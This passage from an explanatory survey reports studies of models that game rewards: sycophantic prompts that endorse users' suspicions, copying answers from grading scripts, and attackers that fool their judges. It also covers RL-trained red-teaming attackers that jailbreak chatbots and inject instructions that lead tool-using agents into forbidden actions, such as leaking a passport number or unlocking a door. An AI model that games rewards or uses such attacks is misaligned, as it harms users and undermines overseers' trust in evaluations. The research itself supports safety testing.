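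Finding the relevant lines is harder in a long prompt. The sycophancy prompt also contained rules about bold text, greetings and paragraph length. In PrefPO's evaluation, TextGrad's prompts were much more bloated. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically deletes parts of a prompt that don't contribute to reward. When applied to the sycophancy prompt, it left little more than the test for sorting users and the two kinds of reply.

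They illustrate sanitization on this shortened version, although they didn't combine the two steps in their experiments. The sanitized prompt tells the model to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, to say that there is no scientific evidence, and to recommend professional help such as therapy. It no longer sorts users. With the known exploit removed, the remaining advice suits an environment where users' suspicions are unfounded, but it could still mislead a person whose suspicion was correct.

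Reading optimized prompts can also help developers fix the training. For example, they would know to remove accidental hints from the data if a prompt were about following hints, or to hide the self-criticism from the judge if it were about never admitting flaws. Fixing the reward also protects models trained later in the same environment, including those whose strategies would be harder to read.

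### Learning from a trained teacher

In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. GEPA makes a few large edits, while reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments. Some strategies may be hard to put into words.

To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning, then showed GEPA examples of its work. The examples improved GEPA's results even when they left out the teacher's reasoning. GEPA could therefore learn from a model that doesn't reason in writing or whose reasoning is unintelligible.

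Researchers can also use the method to study a model that has already been trained. If GEPA finds a prompt that makes an ordinary model behave like the teacher, the prompt may describe what the teacher learned. But it describes only the behavior that GEPA reproduced. If the teacher still earns more reward than the prompted model, some of its strategy is missing from the prompt, and the missing part could be an exploit.

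### Exploits that sanitization missed

In a few cases, the sanitizing model removed the main description of a hack but left other text that still encouraged it, so hacking fell but didn't stop. Biddulph and Carroll call this leftover text "remnants".

One remnant came from the hint experiments, where some hints were fake Python scripts that appeared to grade the model's answer. The prompt told the model that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". This made the model copy the answer from the script more often, even though the phrase doesn't mention copying. In the sycophancy experiments, a style rule asking for jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked replies could have a similar effect without any instruction to hack.

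Biddulph and Carroll think that someone who examined such a prompt carefully could probably notice the odd parts and consider whether they were exploits. That seems plausible for the grading script, since a prompt for answering exam questions has no obvious need to mention one. The request for jargon would be easier to mistake for a harmless style preference.

A prompt may also omit an exploit because the frozen model was already using it. In an early version of Word Chain, the task asked the model to explain the strength of each link "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The model often wrote no criticism, even before GEPA had changed anything. This earned a high reward, so optimization didn't need to add it to the prompt. The researchers had to ask more forcefully for a list of possible faults before they could use the environment. Reading a prompt can show what optimization added, but a reviewer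 also needs to test how the model behaves without the optimized prompt.

### A trained prompt writer might behave differently

GEPA trains no policy, so the model that wrote the revisions did not change during optimization. GRPO would update a prompting policy's weights over thousands of prompts, making it more likely to write the kinds of prompts that had succeeded. The experiments therefore don't establish that a policy trained this way would describe its exploits as clearly as the unchanged model did.

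There are reasons to expect that people could often read the prompts. A policy that starts from a chat model writes fluent instructions, and a plain description of an exploit may be the most reliable way to get the frozen model to use it. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect illegible prompts from methods like GEPA unless someone specifically trains the optimizer to write them. They also suggest training the optimizer by reinforcement learning to close the gap in reward.

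Some phrases in the remnants encouraged hacking without describing it. Even without a reward for concealment, a trained policy could learn to use such phrases if they scored as well as an open instruction. They might score better, for example if the frozen model refused an explicit request to deceive a user but complied with a request for a certain kind of jargon. A penalty for prompts that openly describe exploits could have the same result, because the policy could avoid the penalty by being less direct.

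Researchers could test this by training a prompting policy in the same three environments and saving its prompts throughout training. If later prompts produced as much hacking as earlier ones but described it less often, the training would have made the prompts harder to review. Repeating the experiment with and without a KL penalty would show whether a penalty that keeps the wording ordinary also keeps the strategy visible.

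### Three meanings of "readable"

Calling a prompt readable can mean that it is grammatical, that it states its purpose, or that a reader can predict its effect. Prompts often have some of these properties but not others. The ratings below are judgments based on the wording and the reported results.

| Prompt | Grammatical | States its purpose | Effect predictable from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
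| "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" | No | No | No |
| "I love my life (", for making reviews positive | Mostly | No | Partly |
| The line about a logic engine and a grading script | Yes | No | Hardly |
| The full sycophancy prompt | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| The question-answering prompts that kept the JSON-only rule | Yes | Yes | Only partly |

The last row refers to Han and Kim's experiments, in which the rule was still in nearly every optimized prompt but the model often broke it. A reviewer could understand every sentence of such a prompt and still be wrong about what the model would do.

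Software can check for gibberish by measuring perplexity. To check whether a prompt states its purpose, a developer could show it to people who haven't seen the reward and ask them to guess what the reward was. To check whether people can predict the prompt's effects, reviewers could forecast the model's replies to new inputs and compare their forecasts with the actual replies.

Even a language model that reads prompts, transcripts and scores in plain English can misjudge what a revision will do. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for grade-school mathematics. After GEPA optimized the prompt, the frozen model's accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

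## Training a model to find prompts that make another fail

Training an attacker model starts with a goal, such as getting an assistant to mention winning a car, an example from Beutel and colleagues' work on prompt injection. The attacker writes a passage, and software inserts it into material the assistant reads while handling an unrelated request. A judge then checks whether the assistant's reply mentions winning a car, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the main part of the attacker's reward.

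The goal is harmless, but an assistant that follows instructions about a car on a stranger's web page may also follow instructions there about the user's bank account. For a jailbreak, the attacker's prompt goes directly to the frozen model, and the judge checks the reply for harmful content.

### Offensive replies from an early chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, applied this loop at DeepMind to a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions. A smaller model judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The researchers compared four ways of writing questions:

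| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Gopher continues a list headed "List of questions to ask someone" | 3.7% of replies offensive |
| Few-shot | The list begins with earlier questions, mostly ones that drew offensive replies | More offensive replies, similar variety |
| Supervised | Gopher trains on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies | About as many as few-shot, less variety |
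| Reinforcement learning | The supervised model trains further, with the judge's score as reward | Over 40% offensive with the weakest KL penalty |

Even the zero-shot method was useful. Its half a million questions produced 18,444 failures, a rate of 3.7%. Some of these pointed to a specific repair. For example, the chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexia that appeared 546 times in its training data. The automatic questions also exposed failures that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in an earlier dataset written by paid human adversaries.

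Perez and colleagues tried three strengths of KL penalty, which keeps the attacker close to its starting model. With the strongest, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as effective as those of the human adversaries. With the weakest, the chatbot's failure rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had favored these questions because the chatbot often answered offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible. Fixing that one weakness would have stopped most of this attacker's questions from working but taught a developer little about the chatbot's other faults.

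### Why attackers repeat themselves

This narrowing is called *mode collapse*, and it follows from the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average score. Suppose one prompt earns an average score of 0.9 and another earns 0.85. An attacker that uses each half the time averages 0.875, so it can raise its score by dropping the second prompt, however different the two attacks are.

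A KL penalty changes the best policy to

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the starting model writes prompt $x$, $s(x)$ is the judge's score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to write the two prompts above, a $\beta$ of 0.1 makes the better one 1.65 times as common as the other. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, it is about 148 times as common, and the second prompt all but disappears.

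A strong penalty has the opposite problem, because it keeps the policy too close to a starting model that is bad at attacking. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's prompts scores 0.9 and the rest score 0. With a $\beta$ of 1, the best policy still succeeds only about 0.25% of the time.

According to the formula, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would work well in both examples, but the formula describes the ideal end of training, which real training may not reach. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried a range of penalties and found none that gave both effective and varied prompts. One likely reason is that the attacker learns only from prompts it currently writes. Once it settles on a pattern, it rarely samples anything else, so it is unlikely to discover other prompts that work.

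### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues' answer was to reward the attacker for writing something new. In simplified form,

$$r=s-w\times\text{similarity}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, similarity measures how closely the prompt resembles earlier ones, and $w$ sets the size of the penalty for repetition. The table shows the calculation for three invented prompts.

| Prompt | Score | Similarity | Reward with $w=0.5$ | Reward with $w=1$ |
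|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repeat of a successful attack | 0.9 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| A new attack that works fairly well | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| A new prompt that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.5, the new attack beats the repeat even though its score is lower. With a weight of 1, the failed prompt also beats the repeat, so an attacker that can't find a new success does better by writing new but harmless prompts. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weight needs tuning and may depend on the model or task.

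The reward has two novelty terms. One measures how many short word sequences a prompt shares with everything the attacker has written during training. The other compares meanings using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. The reward also includes a bonus for randomness. The randomness bonus alone helped only slightly, and so did sampling words more randomly, because neither depends on what the attacker has already tried.

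The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters. Against two instruction-following models, it found more prompts that worked, and more varied ones, than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Neither model had much safety training, though, and novelty rewards have done worse against models with more. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker with a novelty reward found no successful prompts against Gemma 2B or Llama 2 7B. If almost every prompt fails, the attacker can learn nothing from the judge's score, and novelty may be the only reward it can raise.

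### Separate goals and repeated attempts

Beutel and colleagues tried to get variety from the goals instead. A language model can easily list hundreds of different things an attacker might want, along with a question for judging whether an attack achieved each one. Most of the example attacks it writes fail, but reinforcement learning can make them effective later.

The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and it gets a higher reward for an attack that differs from all of them. The frozen model sees each attempt without the earlier ones, whereas in multi-turn attacks the attacker builds on the model's earlier replies.

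If an attacker uses one template for every goal, the embeddings of its prompts still differ because the topics differ. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compared the rest, which mostly reflects style. They also penalized long prompts, because the attacker could otherwise seem more original by adding irrelevant text.

They multiplied these rewards instead of adding them. Under this rule, with novelty defined as one minus similarity, the new attack in the table above would earn 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The exact repeat and the novel attack that failed would earn nothing, because an attack has to be both successful and original to earn a reward.

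The next table gives their results for jailbreaking GPT-4 Turbo. The success column counts replies that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, and the last column counts replies that met the specific goal the attacker was given. Higher diversity numbers mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Flagged replies | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 | not given |
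| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1% |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 15% |
| Repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 3% |
| Repeated attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 | 3% |

Repeated attempts gave much more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning, with a modest loss of success. But the last column shows that the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the moderation classifier and ignore the goal, which seriously limits this result. Half of the success reward came from the classifier and half from the goal's own question. Someone who asked for attacks on 600 different subjects would have received many attacks on the subjects the classifier flagged most readily.

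The prompt-injection experiment avoided this problem because it measured success only by the goal's own question. The attackers practiced on web pages and were tested on text returned by software tools. In that test, repeated attempts succeeded 42% of the time, or 35% with the style reward. The attackers' overall diversity was close to the untrained model's.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

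Lee and colleagues changed the objective by using a *GFlowNet*, a training method that aims to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, an ordinary attacker would end up using only the first, while a GFlowNet should use them 45%, 30% and 25% of the time.

Training adjusts the attacker to reduce

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

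where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes prompt $x$, $R(x)$ is its reward, and $Z$ is the total reward of all possible prompts, which is 2 in the example. The expression is zero when $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$. Because this has to hold for every prompt, training can reuse old prompts and doesn't depend on what the attacker happens to write now.

As in GFLOWPO, the reward combines the score with the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the attacker favors high scores, and it is hard to tune. A temperature of 0.1 raises each score to the tenth power. If the numbers in the example were scores, this would raise the first prompt's share from 45% to 98%, which is mode collapse again. A higher temperature preserves variety but leaves many weak prompts.

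Lee and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second stage. They saved every prompt from the first stage that scored well and read naturally, returned to the original model, and trained it to imitate all the saved prompts equally. The first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second about two. Against Gemma 2B, the second stage raised the share of prompts that drew toxic replies from 12% to 85%.

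An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did better on that measure, at 98%, but it had learned essentially one prompt. In tests on ten other models, its output worked 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine. The two-stage attacker's prompts worked on all ten, at rates from 23% to 77%. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 7B succeeded against GPT-4o. A varied set of attacks is more likely to include some that exploit weaknesses shared by several models.

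GFlowNets can collapse too. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that training is often unstable and that unreliable scores from the judge make collapse worse. Part of the trouble comes from having to estimate $Z$ during training. The paper's method compares prompts in pairs so that $Z$ cancels out. In the example, the attacker only needs to learn that the first prompt should be 1.5 times as common as the second.

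### Making old attacks stop working

The methods above leave the target unchanged, so an easy attack keeps paying for as long as training lasts. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, remove that incentive by repairing the target at intervals. Each round goes like this:

1. The attacker trains against the target and saves the prompts that work.
2. The researchers train the target to refuse the saved prompts.
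3. They reset the attacker to its starting weights and begin again.

The target is therefore frozen during each round and updated between rounds. An attack that worked in the first round gets little reward in the second, so the attacker has to look for harder ones. Resetting the attacker keeps it from repeating its earlier attacks. The variety of attacks stopped increasing after five rounds. The researchers then trained a final attacker to imitate the successful prompts from every round.

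To test the method, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a target to refuse prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker and another to refuse prompts from Active Attacks. They then tested each copy against the other attacker. Prompts from Active Attacks got past the first copy 31.28% of the time, while the GFlowNet's prompts got past the second only 0.07% of the time. The paper calls this a more than 400-fold improvement, but that ratio depends heavily on how small the 0.07% is. The 31% is more informative because it shows how much a developer would have missed by relying on the GFlowNet alone. The repairs added about 6% to the training time.

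Yun and colleagues also found that the usual measure of variety, the average distance between prompts' embeddings, can be high even when the prompts are similar. Their published examples from the GFlowNet attacker all ask how to find where someone lives or is located, in slightly different words. They therefore also recorded each prompt's category of harm, such as privacy or violent crime, and measured how widely the prompts spread across categories. The GFlowNet and the novelty reward both did much worse on this measure than on embedding distance. Beutel and colleagues similarly found that attacks trained with the curiosity reward looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite a respectable diversity score.

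Active Attacks fixes the target's weaknesses mainly to make the attacker find new kinds of attacks, whereas self-play also aims to train the defender.

### Goals the attacker never practiced

Most of these attackers look for the kinds of harm that one safety classifier detects. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) wanted an attacker that could take any goal described in plain English, including goals nobody had yet built a judge for. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models.

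For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. Combining the examples with the disguises gave 36,220 training instructions. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, was trained with GRPO and received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output the software couldn't read.

The training goals were mostly offensive speech, such as insults, threats and profanity. The attacker succeeded in 85% of its attempts on these, compared with 34% for the same model before training. The unseen goals were largely about code, such as getting the target to write malware or to import software packages that don't exist. Someone can register a package under such an invented name and fill it with harmful code. On the unseen goals, training raised the success rate from 21% to 29%. A version trained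 against a different target reached 38%, but it had done worse in the validation tests the researchers used to choose the best attacker.

So some skill transferred, though much less than one might expect from the 85%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because a language model judged the trained goals and garak's own detectors judged the unseen ones. Both attackers scored zero on some unseen goals because the generated instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for. In one case, the detector checked for an image link, but the instructions didn't make clear that the target had to produce an image.

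Success on some unseen goals peaked after one pass through the training data and then declined, probably because the attacker was specializing in the goals it practiced. Training also made successful attacks slightly more alike on average. Adding a reward for diversity improved both variety and transfer in one setup but made training collapse completely in another.

Qwen3-8B had been through safety training, whereas Beutel and colleagues had avoided such models because they feared refusals. The results don't necessarily conflict. Padmakumar and colleagues' instructions presented the work as helping a security engineer, and the model succeeded in a third of its attempts even before it was trained to attack, so it evidently wasn't refusing most of them. The result means that ordinary safety training doesn't prevent people from turning a freely available model into an effective attacker.

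### Searching for behavior other than harmful content

A judge can look for anything someone can describe, so the same training can find failures unrelated to dangerous requests. Perez and colleagues searched for phone numbers in the Gopher chatbot's replies and found some belonging to real people. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) built a more general system and called its prompting policy an *investigator*. Several of these researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that develops tools for understanding AI systems.

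In the simplest version, the investigator receives a sentence and has to find a prompt that makes the frozen model write it exactly. The researchers first send ordinary prompts to the frozen model, record its replies, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. The investigator then writes several prompts for each target sentence, and training favors those that make the frozen model more likely to write the sentence.

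At this point some investigators collapsed onto a single trick, which was to ask the frozen model to repeat the sentence. That works, but it reveals little. A model that repeats a false claim on request may never make that claim unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore trained a series of investigators, each with the reward

$$\log P(y\mid x)-\lambda\log P_{\text{earlier}}(x\mid y)$$

where $y$ is the target sentence, $x$ is the prompt, and $P_{\text{earlier}}$ is the probability that the earlier investigators would have written that prompt. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This differs from a novelty reward based on wording. Two requests to repeat different sentences may share few words, but an investigator that has learned the trick is likely to write both, so the penalty applies to the whole strategy. In the next round, the investigator began opening its prompts with a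 topic or summary that led naturally to the target sentence.

For behavior that has no fixed wording, the researchers supply a question and the answer they hope to draw out. For example, they pair the question of why veins look blue with the common misconception that veins carry blood without oxygen. A judge checks whether the frozen model's reply gives that answer. The investigator models drew out false statements of this kind 85% of the time. They drew out strange behavior described in a psychology manual more than 80% of the time, and succeeded in every case on a set of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B.

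These rates show that an investigator can find prompts that trigger the behavior, but not how often users will encounter it. A model that states a falsehood in 85% of an investigator's attempts may do so very rarely in ordinary use.

Very rare behavior also makes training difficult. If the frozen model shows a behavior once in a million replies, nearly every prompt scores zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish the prompts that came closer. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk by Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann, describes a remedy in which a second model proposes replies, which gives the investigator a more gradual reward. The result, which Transluce calls the propensity bound, is a lower bound on how strongly the frozen model tends toward the behavior. Transluce says on *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown recruiting page, that it has used the bound to train investigators that write realistic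 prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

### How a faulty judge inflates the count

Every success rate in this field depends on a judge, and the judge's score is a proxy reward like any other. Suppose a share $s$ of attacks really work. The judge misses a share $m$ of these and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures. The measured success rate is then

$$s(1-m)+(1-s)f$$

If 2% of attacks work, and the judge misses 10% of the successes and counts 5% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 6.7%. Almost three-quarters of the counted successes are actually failures, because there are so many more failures to misjudge.

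Training the attacker raises $f$ above 5%, because fooling the judge earns the same reward as defeating the frozen model. If $f$ reaches 40%, the measured success rate rises to 41%, even though the share of attacks that work is still 2%.

Padmakumar and colleagues saw reward hacking in early experiments. One of garak's malware detectors checks only whether a reply contains code, because software can't reliably tell harmful code from harmless code. An attacker trained on that detector learned to ask for an unspecified "script for security purposes", and the target replied with ordinary code. The same detector missed real successes, for instance when the target used a programming language the detector didn't recognize. The researchers saw no significant reward hacking in the main experiment, where attackers had many goals and a language model judged the replies against the five questions.

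Some of Hong and colleagues' results may contain similar errors. Their attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies classed as toxic from Llama 2 7B, which had produced no toxic replies on a standard test. The paper's main text shows four of these. In one, the prompt is a question about the most important thing a child can do for a parent, and Llama 2's reply is that a child can't do anything for a parent. The classifier gave this reply an 85% chance of being toxic. All four replies read like muddled refusals of innocent questions, which are faults in Llama 2 but not the toxicity that the researchers were counting. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped much, because one of the four scored 94%.

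### What a fair count needs

The most important safeguard is to measure success with a judge that the attacker didn't train against. Measured this way, the attacker that Beutel and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning falls from a 96% success rate to 0%. Lee and colleagues and Yun and colleagues each used the same type of classifier for training and measurement, so their absolute success rates deserve some caution. Comparisons between methods are a little more reliable, but an attacker that is better at fooling the classifier would also score higher.

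A second automatic judge may share the first one's mistakes, so people should also check a sample. Suppose a judge counts 400 successes in 1,000 attempts. Reviewers read 100 of the 400 and agree with 60, which suggests about 240 real successes. They also read 100 of the 600 supposed failures and find 2 real successes, which suggests another 12. The corrected success rate is about 25%, not 40%. In 2022, Perez and colleagues similarly proposed using an unreliable classifier only to pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm. Some goals require specialist reviewers, such as a security expert to judge how dangerous a piece of code is.

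Reported success also depends on the number of attempts allowed. An attack that works 30% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of ten attempts, both ordinary reinforcement learning and their own method reached 100%, which hid the large differences between them. Success per attempt and success per goal measure different things, and a paper that reports either without the number of attempts is hard to compare with others.

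Results can also vary greatly between training runs. Beutel and colleagues trained each attacker three times. The curiosity reward had a 69% success rate with a spread of 42 points, so a single run could have made the method look much better or much worse.

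## Attackers that hold conversations or target agents

An attacker that holds a conversation, instead of sending a single message, can start with a harmless question and base its next message on the reply. The opening question gets no reward by itself, because the reply to it is harmless too. It helps only if it makes a later message more likely to work, and that may not become clear for several turns.

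*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *state* for all the information the attacker has when it writes its next message. The state consists of the goal and, for each earlier turn, the attacker's private reasoning, its message and the reply. The frozen model receives the earlier messages and replies but not the goal or the reasoning, so it may treat a question as ordinary even if someone who knew the goal would find it suspicious.

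### Learning from branching conversations

The method that Guo and colleagues developed, DialTree-RPO (DialTree for short), trains an attacker with 8 billion parameters against a frozen model with only 1 billion. For each of 500 harmful goals, training works like this:

1. The attacker writes four different opening messages, and the frozen model replies to each.
2. A safety classifier scores the replies. If a reply is harmful, that conversation ends as a success.
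3. Software drops conversations in which the attacker broke the output format or strayed from the goal. If more than 32 remain, it keeps 32 at random.
4. The attacker continues each remaining conversation in four different ways. This repeats for up to five turns.
5. Each finished conversation gets a reward of 1 if any reply was harmful and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares up to 32 conversations about the same goal and updates the attacker.

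Without the limit in the third step, five turns of four-way branching would produce 1,024 conversations for every goal.

Branching gives the attacker better evidence about its early messages. Suppose it tries two openings and follows each with four different second messages:

| Opening | Successes | Failures | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Half of the eight conversations succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. Opening A becomes more likely and opening B less likely, although neither drew a harmful reply. If the attacker had held only one conversation from each opening, the one from A would have had a one-in-four chance of failing and making A look like a bad choice. In smaller training runs, branching raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 points over separate conversations. Dropping malformed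 and off-topic conversations had an even larger effect, as the success rate fell by 25 points without this step.

The update also broke the attacker's output format. Guo and colleagues had first trained the attacker on 397 example conversations, partly to stop it from refusing and partly to teach it to mark where its reasoning ended and its message began. Most early conversations in reinforcement learning failed, and GRPO made everything in them less likely, including the markers. Within 40 steps, nearly every conversation was malformed and the reward had dropped almost to zero. The researchers fixed this by leaving the markers out of the update whenever a conversation scored below its group's average.

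In the final tests, the attacker held one unbranched conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 new harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4o, which was not used in the training reward, rated a reply at the highest of five harm levels. For 6 of the 12 models tested, the table shows the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded, along with the best result from eight earlier methods.

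| Frozen model | DialTree | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.0 | 54.5 |
| o3-mini | 86.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| Grok 4 | 75.0 | 30.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5 | 32.0 |

DialTree averaged 81.5% across the 12 models, none of which it had trained against. The judge seems fairly reliable, because three human experts rated 132 exchanges and their ratings agreed well with its own.

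The share of conversations in which the frozen models gave a reply with the highest harm rating rose from 26.1% at the first turn to about 60% at the fourth. But attackers trained on seven-turn conversations did slightly worse than those trained on five-turn ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that a single reward at the end gives too little guidance over so many turns.

### Separating the strategy from the wording

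*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) divides the attacker's job between two policies. The upper policy reads the goal and the conversation and writes a short guide for the next turn, such as a persona to adopt. The lower policy reads the guide and the conversation, but not the goal, and writes the message. Both start from Llama 3 8B.

DialTree has to finish a conversation before it can score the opening. Belaire and colleagues instead train a further model, called a critic, to estimate what a choice of guide will eventually be worth:

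$$Q=H(\text{reply})-H(\text{message})+\gamma V$$

$H$ is a safety classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be unsafe. $V$ is the critic's estimate of the value of the conversation from the next turn on, and $\gamma$ sets how much that value counts. Suppose an opening message and its reply both score 0, but the critic expects 0.8 from the rest of the conversation. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the opening is worth 0.72. Subtracting the message's own score favors messages that look harmless, which makes the attack harder to detect.

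The lower policy gets credit for individual words, based on how much the score changes when software removes one or two important words at a time from a message.

The researchers attacked Llama 3.1 8B in conversations of up to five turns to measure what each policy contributed. With neither policy trained, the attack succeeded on 2.1% of requests. Training only the upper policy raised the rate to 40.7%, training only the lower one to 47.0%, and training both to 75.2%. In these tests the frozen model received only the latest message. When it received the whole conversation, the rate fell to 62.5%. With 30 turns, the attack succeeded on 95% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 55% against GPT-4o.

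DialTree's 86% against GPT-4o isn't directly comparable with this 55%. Both studies tested an older method, X-Teaming, against GPT-4o on requests from the same benchmark. It scored 48% in Guo and colleagues' tests but 17.5% in Belaire and colleagues' tests, even though Belaire and colleagues allowed 30 turns. Differences in set-up and judging can evidently change a result as much as a better attack can. A classifier like the one that supplied the hierarchical attacker's reward also seems to have judged its tests, so some of the attacker's successes may come from fooling the classifier.

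### When success is an action

If the frozen model can use tools, a program can test whether an attack worked, for example by checking whether the model sent $500 to the attacker's account. When the reward depends on this check, the attacker can't earn it with a reply that merely sounds harmful.

However, a strict check makes learning harder because an attack that nearly works gets the same zero reward as one that comes nowhere close. When every attack in a group scores zero, GRPO provides no training signal. Researchers have therefore added other signals to the reward.

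In *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026), an attacking agent without tools talks to an agent that has them. The attacker, Slingshot, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The other agent, called the operator, is a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that manages simulated email, travel, banking and workplace chat accounts. Slingshot has to get the operator to do something it would normally refuse, such as disclose a customer's passport number. Slingshot sees the operator's replies and shortened tool results, but not its internal workings.

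Its reward is

$$R=(R_{\text{success}}+R_{\text{shape}})\times P_{\text{quit}}\times P_{\text{refusal}}\times P_{\text{gibberish}}$$

$R_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the program finds that the operator took the forbidden action. $R_{\text{shape}}$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how coherent the attack was. A refusal halves the total, and it is multiplied by 0.4 if the operator ends the conversation out of suspicion. Repetitive or garbled text can cut the total by up to 90%.

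This reward can score a failed attack above a successful one. A failed attack rated 0.8 for coherence gets 0.8, while a successful one rated 0.2 gets only 0.6 if the operator refused along the way. But the final results depend only on the program's check, so a high coherence rating can't inflate them. The success rate was 67.0% when training included the coherence rating and 58.5% when it didn't.

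The 67.0% is the average over 41 test tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Before training, the same model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. On tasks that an attacker solved at least once, the average number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. The starting rate was low partly because Nellessen and Kachman chose tasks on which the untrained model succeeded at most 6% of the time. They made all the tasks by changing names, details and phrasing in a set of handwritten scenarios, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

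Unlike DialTree, Slingshot gained little from conversation. Its success rate during training peaked at 77.4% with up to three turns and at 73.1% with a single message. Both versions learned to send short, direct instructions, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected elaborate persuasion. This may be because many of these tasks take only one tool call, so the attacker has less need to work up to its request over several turns.

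### Learning to hide instructions

Two other projects trained attackers for prompt injection, where the attack sits in material that the agent reads. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trains RL-Hammer, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite an instruction such as "Please unlock my front door." A program checks whether the frozen target model made the right tool call with the right details. The attacker needs only this result, so the method works on closed models.

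Training the attacker directly against well-defended models failed because almost every attack earned zero reward. Starting with an easier model and switching later also failed, because the attacker had already specialized in tricks that worked only on the easy one. Wen and colleagues therefore trained it against an easy model and a well-defended one at the same time. An attack earns the full reward if it works on both models and a partial reward if it works on only one. The attacker can learn early on from its successes against the easy model, and it scores higher when a trick also works on the well-defended one.

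They also removed the KL penalty, which had limited the attackers. The attackers' prompts stayed readable, but each attacker tended to use one pattern for every goal. Rewarding diversity mostly led attackers to disguise that pattern.

A full RL-Hammer run makes 40 passes over 310 training cases with 8 attacks per case, which sends about 99,000 attacks to each model. Wen and colleagues note that a provider might detect so many queries and ban the account.

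Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, use far fewer queries and a smaller attacker, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their system, AutoInject, trains on one pair at a time, consisting of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and stops after at most 260 attempts. Its reward is

$$R=\alpha\,r_{\text{sec}}+\beta\,r_{\text{util}}+\gamma\,r_{\text{pref}}$$

$r_{\text{sec}}$ measures whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and $r_{\text{util}}$ measures whether it also finished the user's task. An attack is less likely to be noticed if the agent still finishes that task. For $r_{\text{pref}}$, GPT-4o mini compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better. This lets the attacker learn even when every attack has failed. An outside attacker often couldn't observe $r_{\text{util}}$, so the method can also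 run without it.

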